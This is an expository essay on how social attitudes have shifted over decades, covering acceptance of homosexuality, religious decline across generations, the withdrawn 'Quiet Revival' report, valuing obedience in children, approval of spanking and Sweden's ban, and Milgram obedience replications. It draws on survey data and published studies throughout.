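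Americans at first became less accepting of same-sex relations. Between 1974 and 1987, as the AIDS epidemic began, the share calling them always wrong rose from 66% to 76%. In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) report that the share answering "not wrong at all" was 11.8% in 1973, 13.6% in 1990 and 58.3% in 2018. This implies a shift of 1.4 standard deviations in the underlying attitude, nearly all of it after 1990. In the unweighted General Social Survey data (variable *homosex*), the share peaked at 62% in 2021.

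Support for same-sex marriage rose over much the same years. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* reports support of 27% in 1996, 42% in 2004, 61% in 2016 and a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023, followed by a slight decline. The rise to the peak is a latent shift of 1.2 standard deviations in 26 years. Support grew faster than approval of interracial marriage in percentage points (1.7 a year against 1.4), but slightly more slowly in standard deviations (about 0.45 a decade against 0.5). It has a reputation for rising quickly partly because it started nearer the middle of the scale, where the same shift covers more percentage points.

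The World Values Survey asks people to rate homosexuality from 1, never justifiable, to 10, always justifiable. The Conversation's *The UK now ranks as one of the most socially liberal countries* reports that 12% of the British public thought it justifiable in 1981, 33% in 2009 and 66% in 2022. The estimated shift in underlying attitudes is 1.6 standard deviations over 41 years, and more than half of it came after 2009.

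*Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) combined the WVS ratings of homosexuality, abortion and divorce into an index of acceptance from 0 to 1. Sweden (0.80), Andorra (0.78) and Norway (0.69) scored highest, and Nigeria (0.09), Jordan (0.06), Zimbabwe (0.05) and Bangladesh (0.03) scored lowest. Across 50 societies with repeated surveys, the average rose by 0.10 over about 17 years, roughly a third of a standard deviation. The index rose by more than 0.05 in 37 societies and fell by more than 0.05 in 5.

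Opinion on homosexuality has also moved in some countries outside the West. The Pew Research Center, which asks a different question, found that between 2002 and 2019 the share of people who think society should accept homosexuality rose from 33% to 54% in South Africa, from 25% to 44% in South Korea and from 54% to 69% in Mexico. It fell from 22% to 14% in Russia.

### How much of the change came from people changing their minds?

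Kranjac and Wagmiller split the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations between 1973 and 2018 into change within birth cohorts and change from younger cohorts replacing older ones. Their equation predicts whether a person answers "not wrong at all" from the survey year and the person's birth year. Among people born in the same year, the share giving that answer rose by an average of 0.60 percentage points a year, or 27 points over the 45 years. Each later birth year added 0.42 points. The average respondent in 2018 was born about 41 years after the average respondent in 1973, so cohort replacement contributed 17 points.

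| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 points | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The parts do not add up exactly to the totals because straight lines fit the data imperfectly.

Before 1991 the national average barely changed, because more accepting cohorts were arriving while people already in the population were becoming less accepting. After that, cohort replacement sped up only moderately, from about 0.3 points a year to 0.5, while change within cohorts went from −0.3 points a year to +1.3. Replacement alone would have brought acceptance to only about 29% by 2018.

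The within-cohort figures include any effect of ageing, and they count anyone who still disapproves but no longer admits it as having changed their minds. Kranjac and Wagmiller also cite a 2020 analysis by Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey of repeated interviews with the same people. Kiley and Vaisey found that most American attitudes change mainly as younger cohorts replace older ones, but that attitudes to gay men and lesbians are an important exception.

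Views of premarital sex fit the usual pattern. In *Sexual morality*, the computer scientist Allen Downey estimates that more than 70% of Americans born in 1900 thought premarital sex was always or almost always wrong, compared with close to 10% of those born in the 2000s. After adjusting for these differences between cohorts, he finds that opinion varied by only about 8 percentage points between its strictest and most lenient years. National disapproval therefore fell slowly, from about 47% in 1972 to 20% in 2024, as older people died.

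### Why did attitudes to homosexuality change so fast?

The simplest explanation for the growing acceptance of gay people is that far more people discovered they knew someone gay. The share of Americans who told pollsters that a friend, relative or colleague had come out to them rose from about a quarter in 1985 to three-quarters in 2013. Gay people are born into families of every class, religion and political party, so people who would never have chosen to meet a gay person found that they had a gay relative. People prejudiced against racial minorities had no comparable chance of discovering that a relative belonged to one. But gay people are also more willing to come out to someone tolerant, so part of the link between knowing gay people and accepting them exists because the acceptance came first.

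Campaigners also changed the public debate, which was mostly about sin and sexual conduct in the 1980s but about equal rights and marriage by the 2000s. A religious conservative could support a legal right without giving up a belief about sin. Among Americans who attend services every week, a third support same-sex marriage but only 24% find same-sex relations morally acceptable, so some do take this position. They cannot account for most of the change, though. In 2022, 71% of all Americans supported same-sex marriage and 71% called gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable, so most supporters must have held both views.

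Acceptance had been rising for more than a decade when Massachusetts held the first legal same-sex weddings in the United States in 2004, so changes in the law cannot have started the trend, though they may have speeded it up. Acceptance in the GSS grew by 1.2 points a year from 1990 to 2004 and by 1.9 points a year afterwards. It rose from 49% in 2014 to 58% in 2018, a period in which the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. But growing public support also made the new laws easier to pass, and a team led by the psychologist Eugene Ofosu found that anti-gay feeling rose after the ruling in states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves. Kranjac and Wagmiller say their figures cannot show which of these causes mattered.

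### Why did sexual norms change later than others?

Alexander and colleagues offer an explanation for why support for sexual freedom starts to rise later than support for other freedoms. Where many children die and most people are poor, families need many births to survive. Almost every traditional culture has encouraged these births by putting women's sexuality under male control, and religions have backed these rules especially strongly. As people live longer, have fewer children and spend more years in education, they gain more from being free to choose, so they come to value freedom more. They extend this to sexual freedom only where religion also loses influence, which delays the change.

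Their data broadly match this order. Across 93 societies, average support on the same 0-to-1 scale was 0.56 for gender equality, 0.44 for personal autonomy, 0.36 for giving ordinary people a say and 0.31 for sexual freedom. In eleven rich societies between 1981 and 2008, support for sexual freedom rose the most, by 0.20, while support for gender equality rose by 0.10. The levels are weaker evidence than the changes, because a question about divorce and a question about women's education may set different thresholds for support.

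The theory explains differences between countries better than it explains when values changed. Americans were already living longer and studying more in the 1970s and 1980s, but their acceptance of homosexuality did not change in those decades. Under the theory, people's values also become harder to change with age, so younger generations should do most of the changing. In the United States, however, people in existing cohorts changing their views accounted for more of the shift than younger cohorts replacing older ones. Alexander and colleagues also combine homosexuality, abortion and divorce in one index, which treats them as parts of a single outlook, although American opinion on abortion has followed a very different course.

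### Affairs and abortion

Americans have not become more accepting of affairs. The share calling extramarital sex always wrong averaged 70.5% between 1973 and 1980, reached 83.3% in 2008 and was 80.8% in 2012. In a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, nine in ten adults called an affair morally wrong. Smith and Son point out that young and old barely differ on this question, so the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones has had little effect on overall opinion.

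Downey suggests that objections based on immediate harm last longer than objections based on religion or social convention. An affair breaks a promise to a particular person, and people who think sex is a private matter can still condemn that. Disapproval of sex between young teenagers partly supports him, since it held steady for two decades, but it has fallen by about 15 points since 2005.

Abortion is a separate case, because opinion has moved repeatedly but the generations hardly differ. Rainey and Jackson (2026), in *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, used GSS surveys from 1972 to 2022 that asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion in each of six situations, such as after a rape or because she wants no more children. They compared five generations, from people born in 1928 to those born after 1996, allowing for age and survey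 year. Most differences in the number of situations in which people supported legal abortion were 0.1 or 0.2 (0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations). The largest, between Baby Boomers and Millennials, was at most 0.15 standard deviations, with Boomers more supportive.

The year of the survey mattered far more than age or generation. When Rainey and Jackson left it out of their model, the model's power to explain people's answers fell by about 53%, compared with 13% for age and 7% for generation. Support for legal abortion fell in the 1980s, recovered in the 1990s, fell again in the early 2000s and then slowly recovered. It was highest in 2022, when most of that year's interviews took place after the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion. Age had a smaller effect, with a typical 25-year-old accepting legal abortion in 4.0 of the six situations and a typical 80-year-old in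 3.6.

Rainey and Jackson separate the effects of age, period and generation partly by grouping people into generations at least 16 years wide. Cohorts defined by events in the history of abortion law might differ more from one another. But if their estimates are roughly right, the gap between young and old in any single poll mostly reflects age and the public mood at the time, and the deaths of older Americans will have little effect on public opinion about abortion.

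## How much religion is lost from one generation to the next?

Young and old people differ a great deal in how religious they are in most of the world, including the United States, where they barely differ over abortion. The size of the gap depends on which aspect of religion researchers measure. They usually separate belonging (saying that one has a religion), attendance at services, belief, and the importance a person gives to religion. For example, a man may call himself Catholic but go to Mass only for funerals and doubt that God exists.

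Belief is the hardest of these to track, because the same answer can mean different things. *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe* (Voas 2009) cites a 2001 Scottish survey in which people who said they believed in God split about equally between a personal creator, a higher power or life-force, and just "something there". The share of believers could therefore stay steady while their idea of God became much vaguer.

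### Grandparents and grandchildren in Europe

Voas used the first European Social Survey, which covered 22 countries in 2002 and 2003. He combined answers about religious affiliation, attendance, prayer, the importance of religion and how religious people considered themselves into one scale, then compared people born in successive five-year periods. In every country except Israel, later cohorts were less religious than earlier ones, and the decline was nearly linear. People born in the early 1980s scored on average one point lower than those born in the late 1920s, roughly their grandparents' generation. The gap was between 0.88 and 1.27 points in two-thirds of the countries. Young Italians were closer in religiosity to older Swedes than to their own grandparents' generation.

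The generations differed greatly on some individual questions. In Ireland, 78% of people born before the Second World War prayed every day, compared with just over a quarter of those born since 1965. That is a latent shift of about 1.4 standard deviations.

Voas thinks ageing is a poor explanation for these gaps. Attendance fell substantially in every European country in the last three decades of the twentieth century, which would not have happened if each cohort had grown as devout as its parents. He also cites longer-term studies in Britain and Germany that found differences between cohorts, not an effect of age.

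*Religiosity Decline in Europe* (Koscielniak, Bojanowska and Gasiorowska, 2022) found smaller gaps over a shorter span. Among nearly 30,000 people in the survey's 2014 round, Baby Boomers were more religious than Generation X, who were more religious than Generation Y (born 1977–1997). Boomers and Generation Y differed by about 0.3 SD. A second analysis, which covered nine rounds from 2002 to 2019, found that people born between 1928 and 1945 were about 0.6 SD more religious than Generation Y.

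Unlike Voas, Koscielniak and colleagues concluded that people also become more religious as they age, and in their model age mattered somewhat more than generation. But they treated everyone born within a span of up to 21 years as one generation. Someone born in 1928 is older than someone born in 1945 but also belongs to an earlier cohort, so part of the ageing effect in their model may be a difference between cohorts.

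### What happens when parents pass on half their religion

Suppose that 80% of a country's adults are religious, and that half the children of religious parents become religious, but almost none of the children of non-religious parents do. Then about 40% of the next generation is religious, and about 20% of the one after that. This is a fall of three-quarters in two generations, even if nobody changes their mind as an adult. The latent shift is 1.7 SD, about half the size of the shift in American approval of interracial marriage since 1958.

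The result depends on the assumptions. If 5% of the children of non-religious parents become religious, 23% of the grandchildren are religious instead of 20%, and the share eventually settles at about 9%. If instead religious parents have twice as many children as other parents, 31% of the grandchildren are religious. If they also pass their religion on to nine children in ten, the share stays at 80% indefinitely.

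*Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity*, a computer simulation of secularisation, supports the idea that weaker transmission between generations drives the decline. It compared simulated populations with nine rounds of the European Social Survey, and weaker transmission matched the survey data better than ageing or events that affected everyone. However, the simulation was built around Voas's theory, so it is not a fully independent test.

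Transmission also seems to be weakening in the United States. The Pew Charitable Trusts report that among people who had a highly religious upbringing, young adults are less likely than older people to be highly religious now.

### American adolescents from 1966 to 2014

Comparing people of the same age in different years removes the effect of ageing altogether. Twenge, Exline and colleagues (2015), in *Generational and Time Period Differences in American Adolescents’ Religious Orientation, 1966–2014*, did this with surveys of 11.2 million American school pupils and new college students. The longest school series covers 12th graders, who are mostly 17 or 18:

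| 12th graders | 1976–79 | 2010–13 | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have no religion | 10% | 23% | 0.5 SD |
| Never attend services | 10% | 21% | 0.5 SD |
| Attend about weekly or more | 40% | 30% | 0.3 SD |
| Say religion is not important | 12% | 22% | 0.4 SD |

The estimated latent shift in how important religion is to teenagers is probably too large. On the full four-point scale, the average fell by only 0.17 standard deviations, while the spread of answers grew. More teenagers had no interest in religion, but many others cared about it as much as teenagers had in the 1970s.

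The share of new college students with no religion rose from 9% in the late 1960s to 25% in the early 2010s. Over roughly the last 40 years of that period, the share who said their mother had no religion rose from 3% to 12%. So more students were growing up without a religion, and many others had dropped their parents' religion by the time they reached college.

The decline was very uneven. Among 12th graders, attendance fell by 0.42 standard deviations for liberals and 0.07 for Black students, and did not fall for conservatives. Some of the political difference may arise because teenagers who lose interest in religion also stop calling themselves conservative. Twenge and colleagues could not tell whether belief in God had changed, because the surveys did not ask about it.

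### Does attendance fall first?

In some countries the young differ from the old mainly in how often they attend services, and in others mainly in whether they claim a religion. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *The three stages of religious decline around the world* that these countries are at different points in the same process. People first stop attending, then religion becomes less important to them, and finally they stop claiming a religion. They give up the most demanding commitment first and the least demanding last, over many generations. Parents who no longer attend may still teach their children to believe, but the children are less likely to be convinced if their parents don't act on what they teach.

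Stolz and colleagues compared adults under 40 with those aged 40 and over in Pew surveys from 111 countries, looking at weekly attendance, the importance of religion in people's lives, and religious affiliation. In most countries the younger group was less religious. In Senegal, a very religious country, the two groups differed only in weekly attendance. In Denmark, one of the least religious, they differed mostly in affiliation. Countries in between tended to have gaps in all three measures. World Values Survey and European Values Study data from 58 countries showed the same pattern.

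This pattern could appear even if religion did not decline in stages. Suppose that religiosity follows a single bell curve, and that the young are 0.3 SD less religious than the old everywhere. Attending weekly requires a lot of religiosity, and claiming a religion requires little. In two invented countries, the results might be:

| | Religious country, 40 and over | Religious country, under 40 | Secular country, 40 and over | Secular country, under 40 |
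|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend weekly | 50% | 38% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Religion very important | 90% | 84% | 15% | 9% |
| Have a religion | 99% | 98% | 50% | 38% |

The young differ from the old by the same amount in both hypothetical countries, but the gap appears in attendance in one and in affiliation in the other. Across real countries, answers to the three questions are closely correlated, with a single dimension accounting for 88% of the variation. The "stages" may therefore be one decline, measured by three questions of different strictness. Either way, a survey will miss the early part of the decline if it asks only about affiliation, and the end if it asks only about attendance.

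American 12th graders only partly fit the proposed order. Their attendance at religious services fell in the 1980s, while the importance they gave to religion was about the same in the early 2000s as in the late 1970s. But the share with no religion also rose before importance fell, from 10% to 18% by the early 2000s.

Stolz and colleagues followed 17 countries over time and estimated that the full transition takes nearly 250 years. The surveys cover only 40 years, so the estimate depends on assuming that all countries move along the same path at the same average speed. Some clearly don't, such as South Africa, which became more religious on all three measures.

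### Countries where the young are as religious as the old

In Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali, which are among the most religious countries in the data, young people are nearly as religious as older people, or more religious. Stolz and colleagues think that the decline has not started there yet. Their theory allows for this, which makes it hard to refute, because any very religious country without a gap can count as one where the decline has yet to begin. In majority-Muslim countries, young people attend worship less than older people and consider religion less important, but they are not yet less likely to identify with a religion, and nobody knows whether that will change.

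Hackett (2025) reports that many older people in Israel are secular migrants from the former Soviet Union, while a large share of the young have Orthodox or ultra-Orthodox parents. Very religious Israelis also have more children than secular ones. This resembles the version of the transmission example in which large families and successful teaching keep religion from declining.

Formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, such as Russia, Serbia and Georgia, also have small gaps between young and old. In some of them the young are more religious, after a revival that followed the end of communism. Formerly communist countries that are mostly Catholic or Protestant, such as Poland and Lithuania, fit the usual pattern, in which the young are less religious.

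The religious share of the world's population could rise for decades even as religion declines within most countries, because the most religious countries have the fastest-growing populations.

### The levelling-off in the United States

In 2007, 78% of American adults called themselves Christian, according to America Magazine (2025). A Pew Research Center survey of 36,908 adults, published in February 2025, found that the share had fallen to slightly above 60%, though it had been fairly stable since 2019. PRRI (2026), a polling organisation that specialises in religion, surveyed 40,000 adults in 2025 and found that 66% were Christian and 28% had no religion, almost the same as in 2024.

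The latest Pew figures, from October 2026, show little change since 2020. Mbah (2026), in *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?*, reports that 70% of adults identify with a religion, compared with 71% in 2020. The youngest adults are unusual:

| Born | Attend at least monthly | Pray daily | Religion very important | Identify with a religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 41% | 34% | 36% | 59% |
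| 2000–2003 | 27% | 26% | 27% | 50% |
| All adults | 33% | 47% | 44% | 70% |

People aged about 18 to 22 attend religious services more often than adults as a whole, but they pray less and are less likely to have a religion. In this age group, 47% of men attend at least monthly, compared with 35% of women, a reversal Pew had not seen before. In earlier Pew surveys, the youngest adults sometimes started out relatively religious and then became less so (Religion Unplugged, *US Religious Attendance Holds Steady, With Mixed Results For Young Adults*, 2026). Many people that age still live with their parents or have only recently moved out. Cooperman's *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (2026) finds no clear evidence that any cohort Pew can follow over time has become more religious.

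Six years is too short a time to tell whether the decline between generations has ended. Suppose that over six years 8% of adults die and young adults replace them, and that 80% of those who died had a religion but only 55% of their replacements do. The share of all adults with a religion would then fall by two percentage points. The measured fall was one point, and sampling error could easily account for the difference.

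The Christian share fell by about 15 points between 2007 and 2019. Cohort replacement at a similar pace would explain perhaps 4 to 6 of those points, and most of the rest presumably came from adults who stopped calling themselves Christian. This faster kind of change seems to have stopped. If adults are no longer leaving, the national figure could stay almost flat for several years while the generations remain far apart.

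### The claimed revival among young British adults

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, based on surveys by the polling firm YouGov. It reported that the share of 18- to 34-year-olds in England and Wales who regularly went to church had more than tripled between 2018 and 2024. Newspapers and broadcasters repeated the claim for months.

YouGov's respondents had signed up to take surveys for rewards. Surveys that choose people at random found no revival, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026). In the Labour Force Survey, which covers more than 50,000 people a quarter, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who called themselves Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of that age group who were Christian and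 went to church at least monthly was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. Both surveys moved away from face-to-face interviews during the pandemic, at least for a time. The change may have affected these figures by a few points, but it could hardly have hidden a tripling.

People who sign up for paid surveys sometimes click through the questions without reading them, and young respondents seem especially likely to do so. In one such American survey, 12% of young adults said they were licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine. A small number of false answers can make a rare behaviour look several times more common than it is. If 5% of young adults go to church and a tenth of the sample say yes to everything, the survey will show about 15% going to church.

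The Bible Society defended its report until March 2026, when YouGov admitted that its 2024 data were flawed. The society then withdrew the report. The Baptist Times' *Quiet Revival report withdrawn* quotes the explanation that "key quality control technologies had not been activated". YouGov said it could now identify some respondents as fraudulent.

NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026), which reports British Social Attitudes results from autumn 2025, found that 4% of adults under 35 attended a Christian service every week. The figure has been between 3% and 5% since 2017. Over the same years, weekly attendance among people aged 70 and over halved, from 18% to 9%. Churchgoers who think their congregations are getting younger may therefore be right, but mainly because fewer older people attend.

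The Bible Society's chief executive said in an interview in Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?* (2026) that the society would repeat the survey with YouGov later in 2026, using the same method but adding the missing safeguards. Those checks should remove many of the false answers, but the respondents will still be people who volunteered for surveys, not a random sample of young people.

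## How far have obedience and the physical punishment of children lost approval?

In 1924, half of a sample of mothers in Muncie, Indiana, named loyalty to the church among the three qualities they most wanted in their children. Almost as many named strict obedience. By 1978 both shares had fallen by more than half, and three-quarters of mothers in the city named independence.

### What parents want in a child

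The sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd, who called the city "Middletown", asked 141 mothers to choose from a list of 15 qualities. In 1978 another team put the same list to 333 married women there. Alwin (1988), in *Historical Changes in Parental Orientations to Children*, compares the answers:

| Among the three most important qualities | 1924 | 1978 | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict obedience | 45% | 17% | 0.8 SD less |
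| Loyalty to the church | 50% | 22% | 0.8 SD less |
| Good manners | 31% | 23% | 0.2 SD less |
| Independence | 25% | 76% | 1.4 SD more |

The share of mothers choosing independence rose about as much in these 54 years as American acceptance of same-sex relations did between 1973 and 2018. But each mother could choose only three qualities, so one who added independence had to drop another, and she may have dropped obedience while still wanting it as much as before.

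The 1924 sample was small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and it contained far fewer of what the Lynds called "business class" families than the 1978 sample. In 1924, 46% of business-class mothers chose independence, compared with 17% of working-class mothers. If the 1978 sample had had the same mix of classes as the 1924 one, about 71% would have chosen independence instead of 76%, so the change in class mix explains little of the rise.

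Both surveys also asked women how their mothers would have answered about thirty years earlier. In 1924, 64% thought their mothers would have chosen strict obedience, compared with 44% in 1978. Grown children may remember their parents as stricter than they were, and Alwin warns against relying on such memories. If the answers are accurate, support for strict obedience fell before 1924, held steady until the 1940s and then fell again.

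National surveys show an uneven decline in the value Americans place on obedience in children. In 1964 about half of American fathers put obedience among the three most desirable of 13 qualities. When the General Social Survey (GSS) asked all adults a similar question, 30% did so in 1973–75 and 33% in 1983–84, so the decline had stopped for a time. In the later surveys, 35% of the youngest adults chose obedience, compared with 25% of those aged 35 to 44. Alwin links the long decline to more years of schooling and less churchgoing. He could not tell whether these social changes altered people's values or whether a wider cultural change caused both the social changes and the shift in values.

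In 1986 the GSS began asking which of five things is most important for a child to learn "to prepare him or her for life". The share choosing "to obey" fell from 23% that year to 10% in 2018, according to Demo Memo's *What's the Most Important Thing Children Should Learn?* (2021). A later Demo Memo post (2022) gives 6% for 2021, with little difference between adults under 45 (4%) and older ones (7%). The latent shift from 1986 is 0.6 SD up to 2018 and 0.8 SD up to 2021, but the survey moved to the web in 2021, which may have affected the answers.

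Between 1986 and 2018, the share of Americans who put obedience first fell, but so did the share who put thinking for oneself first, from 51% to 42%. Hard work gained most, rising from 11% to 28%.

British opinion moved faster. In the World Values Survey (WVS), people pick up to five especially important qualities for children from a list. *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness*, from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports that 50% of people in Britain picked obedience in 1998 and only 11% in 2022, a latent shift of 1.2 SD in 24 years. The 1998 figure was the highest on record, so measuring from that year makes the fall look as large as possible. The share picking hard work rose from 29% in 1990 to 48% in 2022, and the share picking imagination rose from 18% to 37%, while at least eight in ten people picked good manners throughout. Many British parents apparently still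 want well-behaved children but no longer call this obedience.

Much of the British change happened within generations. Among people born before the end of the Second World War, the share who picked obedience fell from 56% in 1999 to 24% in 2022. The deaths of the oldest and perhaps strictest members of this group may explain part of the fall, but probably not most of it.

Obedience is still popular in some other countries. In the latest round of the WVS, from 2017 to 2022, 58% of Nigerians, 57% of Mexicans and 56% of Egyptians picked it, compared with 3% of Japanese people. The trend also differs between countries. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) reports that the share of people picking obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

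### American approval of spanking

The GSS measures agreement that it is "sometimes necessary to discipline a child with a good, hard spanking" (full wording in Our World in Data's *Parents who agree with spanking to discipline a child, United States*). Agreement fell from 83.5% in 1986 to 70% in 2014 (HuffPost Canada, 2015), 66% in 2018 (Deseret News, *Which Americans support spanking kids?*, 2021) and 56% by the early 2020s (*As views on spanking shift worldwide, most US adults support it*). The latent shift is 0.6 SD up to 2018 and 0.8 SD over the whole period, though the survey's change of method again makes the drop after 2018 uncertain.

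Americans are politically divided over spanking. In a 2021 survey that Deseret News describes, 68% of conservatives agreed at least to some extent that spanking may be necessary, while 62% of liberals did not think so.

More Americans approve of spanking than do it in any one year. *Corporal Punishment* (Finkelhor, Turner and colleagues, 2019) used a 2014 telephone survey in which parents answered for children under 10 and older children answered for themselves. About 37% of American parents with children under 18 reported using physical punishment in the past year, compared with 60% of parents of three- and four-year-olds. Many parents who did not spank a teenager that year had presumably spanked the same child at four.

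### Sweden before and after the 1979 ban

Sweden was the first country to forbid parents to hit their children. In 1957 it repealed a special legal defence for parents accused of assault, and in 1979 it added a rule to its family law against physical punishment and other abusive treatment. Leviner writes in *The Swedish Prohibition against Corporal Punishment* that the purpose was to change both attitudes and parents' behaviour. The government sent every household with children a brochure on raising them without smacking, according to *The positive impact of prohibition of corporal punishment on children* (2023).

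Most of these figures for Swedish adults' approval of physical punishment come from Durrant's *Findings of International Research on Law Reform*. The 1971 figure comes from the same early series of opinion polls as the 1965 figure.

| Year | Approve | Latent shift per decade since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 53% | – |
| 1971 | 35% | 0.8 SD |
| 1981 | 26% | 0.3 SD |
| 1995 | 11% | 0.4 SD |
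| 2011 | 8% | 0.1 SD |

Parents' behaviour changed even more. In the 1960s, slightly more than 90% of preschool children were smacked by their parents. By the ban's thirtieth anniversary, official figures put the share of children whose parents hit them at about 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In 30 years without spanking, are Swedish children better behaved?*. If the two figures are comparable, the latent shift is 2.6 SD, compared with 1.5 SD for approval. Many Swedish parents in the 1960s evidently smacked their children without thinking it necessary, so they could stop without changing their minds. Some parents may also have stopped admitting to smacking once it was illegal.

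### Did the law lead opinion or follow it?

The psychologist Robert Larzelere argued in *Sweden's smacking ban*, written for campaigners against a British ban, that Swedish attitudes and practices had changed very little since the 1979 ban and far more before it. He is right that the change began early. Approval fell by 18 percentage points between 1965 and 1971, when only about a third of Swedes still thought physical punishment necessary. Durrant (1996), in *The Swedish Ban on Corporal Punishment*, disagrees with Larzelere about the ban's effects but also describes the ban as the end of a process that took decades.

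Larzelere's claim that little changed afterwards fits these figures badly. Approval fell by 27 percentage points between 1965 and 1981 and by 18 points between 1981 and 2011, but the two falls are about equal when expressed as latent shifts, at 0.7 and 0.8 SD. The decline was also slightly faster in the 14 years after 1981 than in the ten years before. The law and its brochures may have caused this, but the figures come from three survey organisations, and small differences in wording could make the pace appear to change.

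Larzelere also pointed out that child abuse cases classed as criminal assaults rose by 489% between 1981 and 1994, and took this as evidence that abuse had increased. But people who come to see hitting a child as violence are more likely to report it, so recorded assaults could rise even as parents hit their children less.

Evidence from the United States suggests that approval can fall without a ban. The country has never had a national ban, and 19 states still allowed schools to use physical punishment in the early 2020s. Yet approval of spanking fell by 0.8 standard deviations between 1986 and the early 2020s, about as much as approval of physical punishment fell in Sweden in the 30 years after 1981, although Swedish approval was already far lower at the start. *The Effect of Banning Corporal Punishment in Europe* (2013), which compares five countries, describes the effects of the Swedish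 ban as still controversial, because a general change in values might explain the fall in violence against children.

Governments elsewhere have acted against majority opinion. New Zealand banned physical punishment in 2007, and in a referendum two years later, 87% of voters said that a smack "as part of good parental correction" should not be a criminal offence. The question's wording encouraged a No vote, but most New Zealanders probably did not support the ban. The British campaign group Children Are Unbeatable!, in *The views of parents and other adults*, says that governments usually introduce bans against majority opinion and that opinion changes quickly afterwards. That may be true, but opinion was often changing already, so a fall in approval of physical punishment after a ban is weak evidence that the ban caused it.

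Twenty-four countries had fully banned the physical punishment of children by 2009, and close to 70 had by 2025. Most of the world's young children still live in countries without a full ban. In 2024 UNICEF estimated that parents and other carers physically punish about 330 million children under five, roughly half of all children that age. In UNICEF's surveys, only about a quarter of carers said that a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. Many people seem to hit children without believing they have to, as in Sweden in the 1960s.

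Wording matters here too, because the WVS question is whether it is justifiable for parents to "beat" children, which sounds worse than spanking. The Policy Institute at King's College London compared 18 countries, and in most of them fewer than one in ten people thought it could be acceptable, but 38% of Nigerians, 22% of Moroccans and 18% of Brazilians did.

### Respect for authority among adults

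Parents who care less about obedience in children may also be less deferential themselves. The political scientist Neil Nevitte argued in *The Decline of Deference* (1996) that attitudes to authority in the family, at work and in politics are connected, and that people in rich democracies became less deferential in all three during the 1980s. He revisited the subject in a chapter of Dalton and Welzel's *The Civic Culture Transformed* (2014), using WVS data from nine rich countries up to 2006.

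The survey asks whether "greater respect for authority" in the near future would be a good thing, a bad thing or neither. Between 1981 and 2006, the share who called it a good thing fell by 26 points in the United States and substantially in Canada, Italy and Sweden, but the decline across the nine countries was modest. The share fell in every cohort in the 1980s and then partly recovered. Older cohorts were more favourable throughout.

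The answers about children changed more. The share of people who picked independence but not obedience as an important quality for children rose by just over 20 percentage points across the nine countries. Nevitte calculates that the rise would have been about 30% smaller if younger cohorts had not replaced older ones, so most of it happened within cohorts. But the survey's list of qualities shrank from 15 in 1981 to ten in the next round, while people could still pick up to five, so each remaining quality was more likely to be picked. This may be why obedience also became more popular in some countries, especially France.

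Nevitte concludes that deference has continued to decline. His evidence is much better for child-rearing than for authority in general, partly because the authority question asks people to compare the future with the present. Someone who thinks respect for authority has collapsed may want more of it, even if a person with the same values might be content in a stricter society. A fall in respect could therefore increase the share of people who call for more. Nevitte notes that answers depend on present conditions, and suggests that this may help explain why people in violent countries such as Iraq so often favour greater respect.

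Other answers do suggest a less deferential public. Willingness to sign petitions, join boycotts or attend demonstrations rose by an average of 17% over the same period. But confidence in government institutions fell by only 4%, and people can lose confidence in a government that performs badly without changing their view of authority.

### Obedience in the laboratory

People's stated views on authority may be a poor guide to whether they obey orders. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. Each volunteer had to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, working up through 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used prompts such as "Please continue" and finally "You have no choice". According to the British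 Psychological Society, 26 of 40 volunteers in one version of the experiment continued to 450 volts.

Universities no longer allow the full experiment because it distressed many of the volunteers. In 2006 the psychologist Jerry Burger ran part of it, stopping at 150 volts, the point at which the actor first demands to be let out. He published the results in 2009. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* explains that he chose this point because 79% of those who continued past it in the original went on to the end, so willingness to continue is a fair guide to full obedience.

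In Burger's main version, 70% were willing to continue, compared with about 83% in Milgram's. If 79% of those willing to continue had gone on to 450 volts, about 55% of Burger's volunteers would have obeyed fully, compared with 65% of Milgram's. A textbook passage in the study notes *Conformity and obedience* gives figures for men only, with 83% willing to continue in 1962 and 67% in 2006. The difference between 83% and 70% is a latent shift of about 0.4 SD, but with only 40 people in each experiment it could easily be due to chance. The true change could be anything from a small rise in obedience to a fall of about 30 points.

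In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), a Polish team led by Doliński and Grzyb repeated the shortened version of Milgram's experiment with 80 people, and 90% pressed the tenth switch. That switch, which PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated* reported as the maximum level, was the maximum only in the short version and was a third of the way along Milgram's row. People were three times as likely to refuse when the supposed victim was a woman, but the researchers warned that the sample was too small to support strong conclusions about this, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

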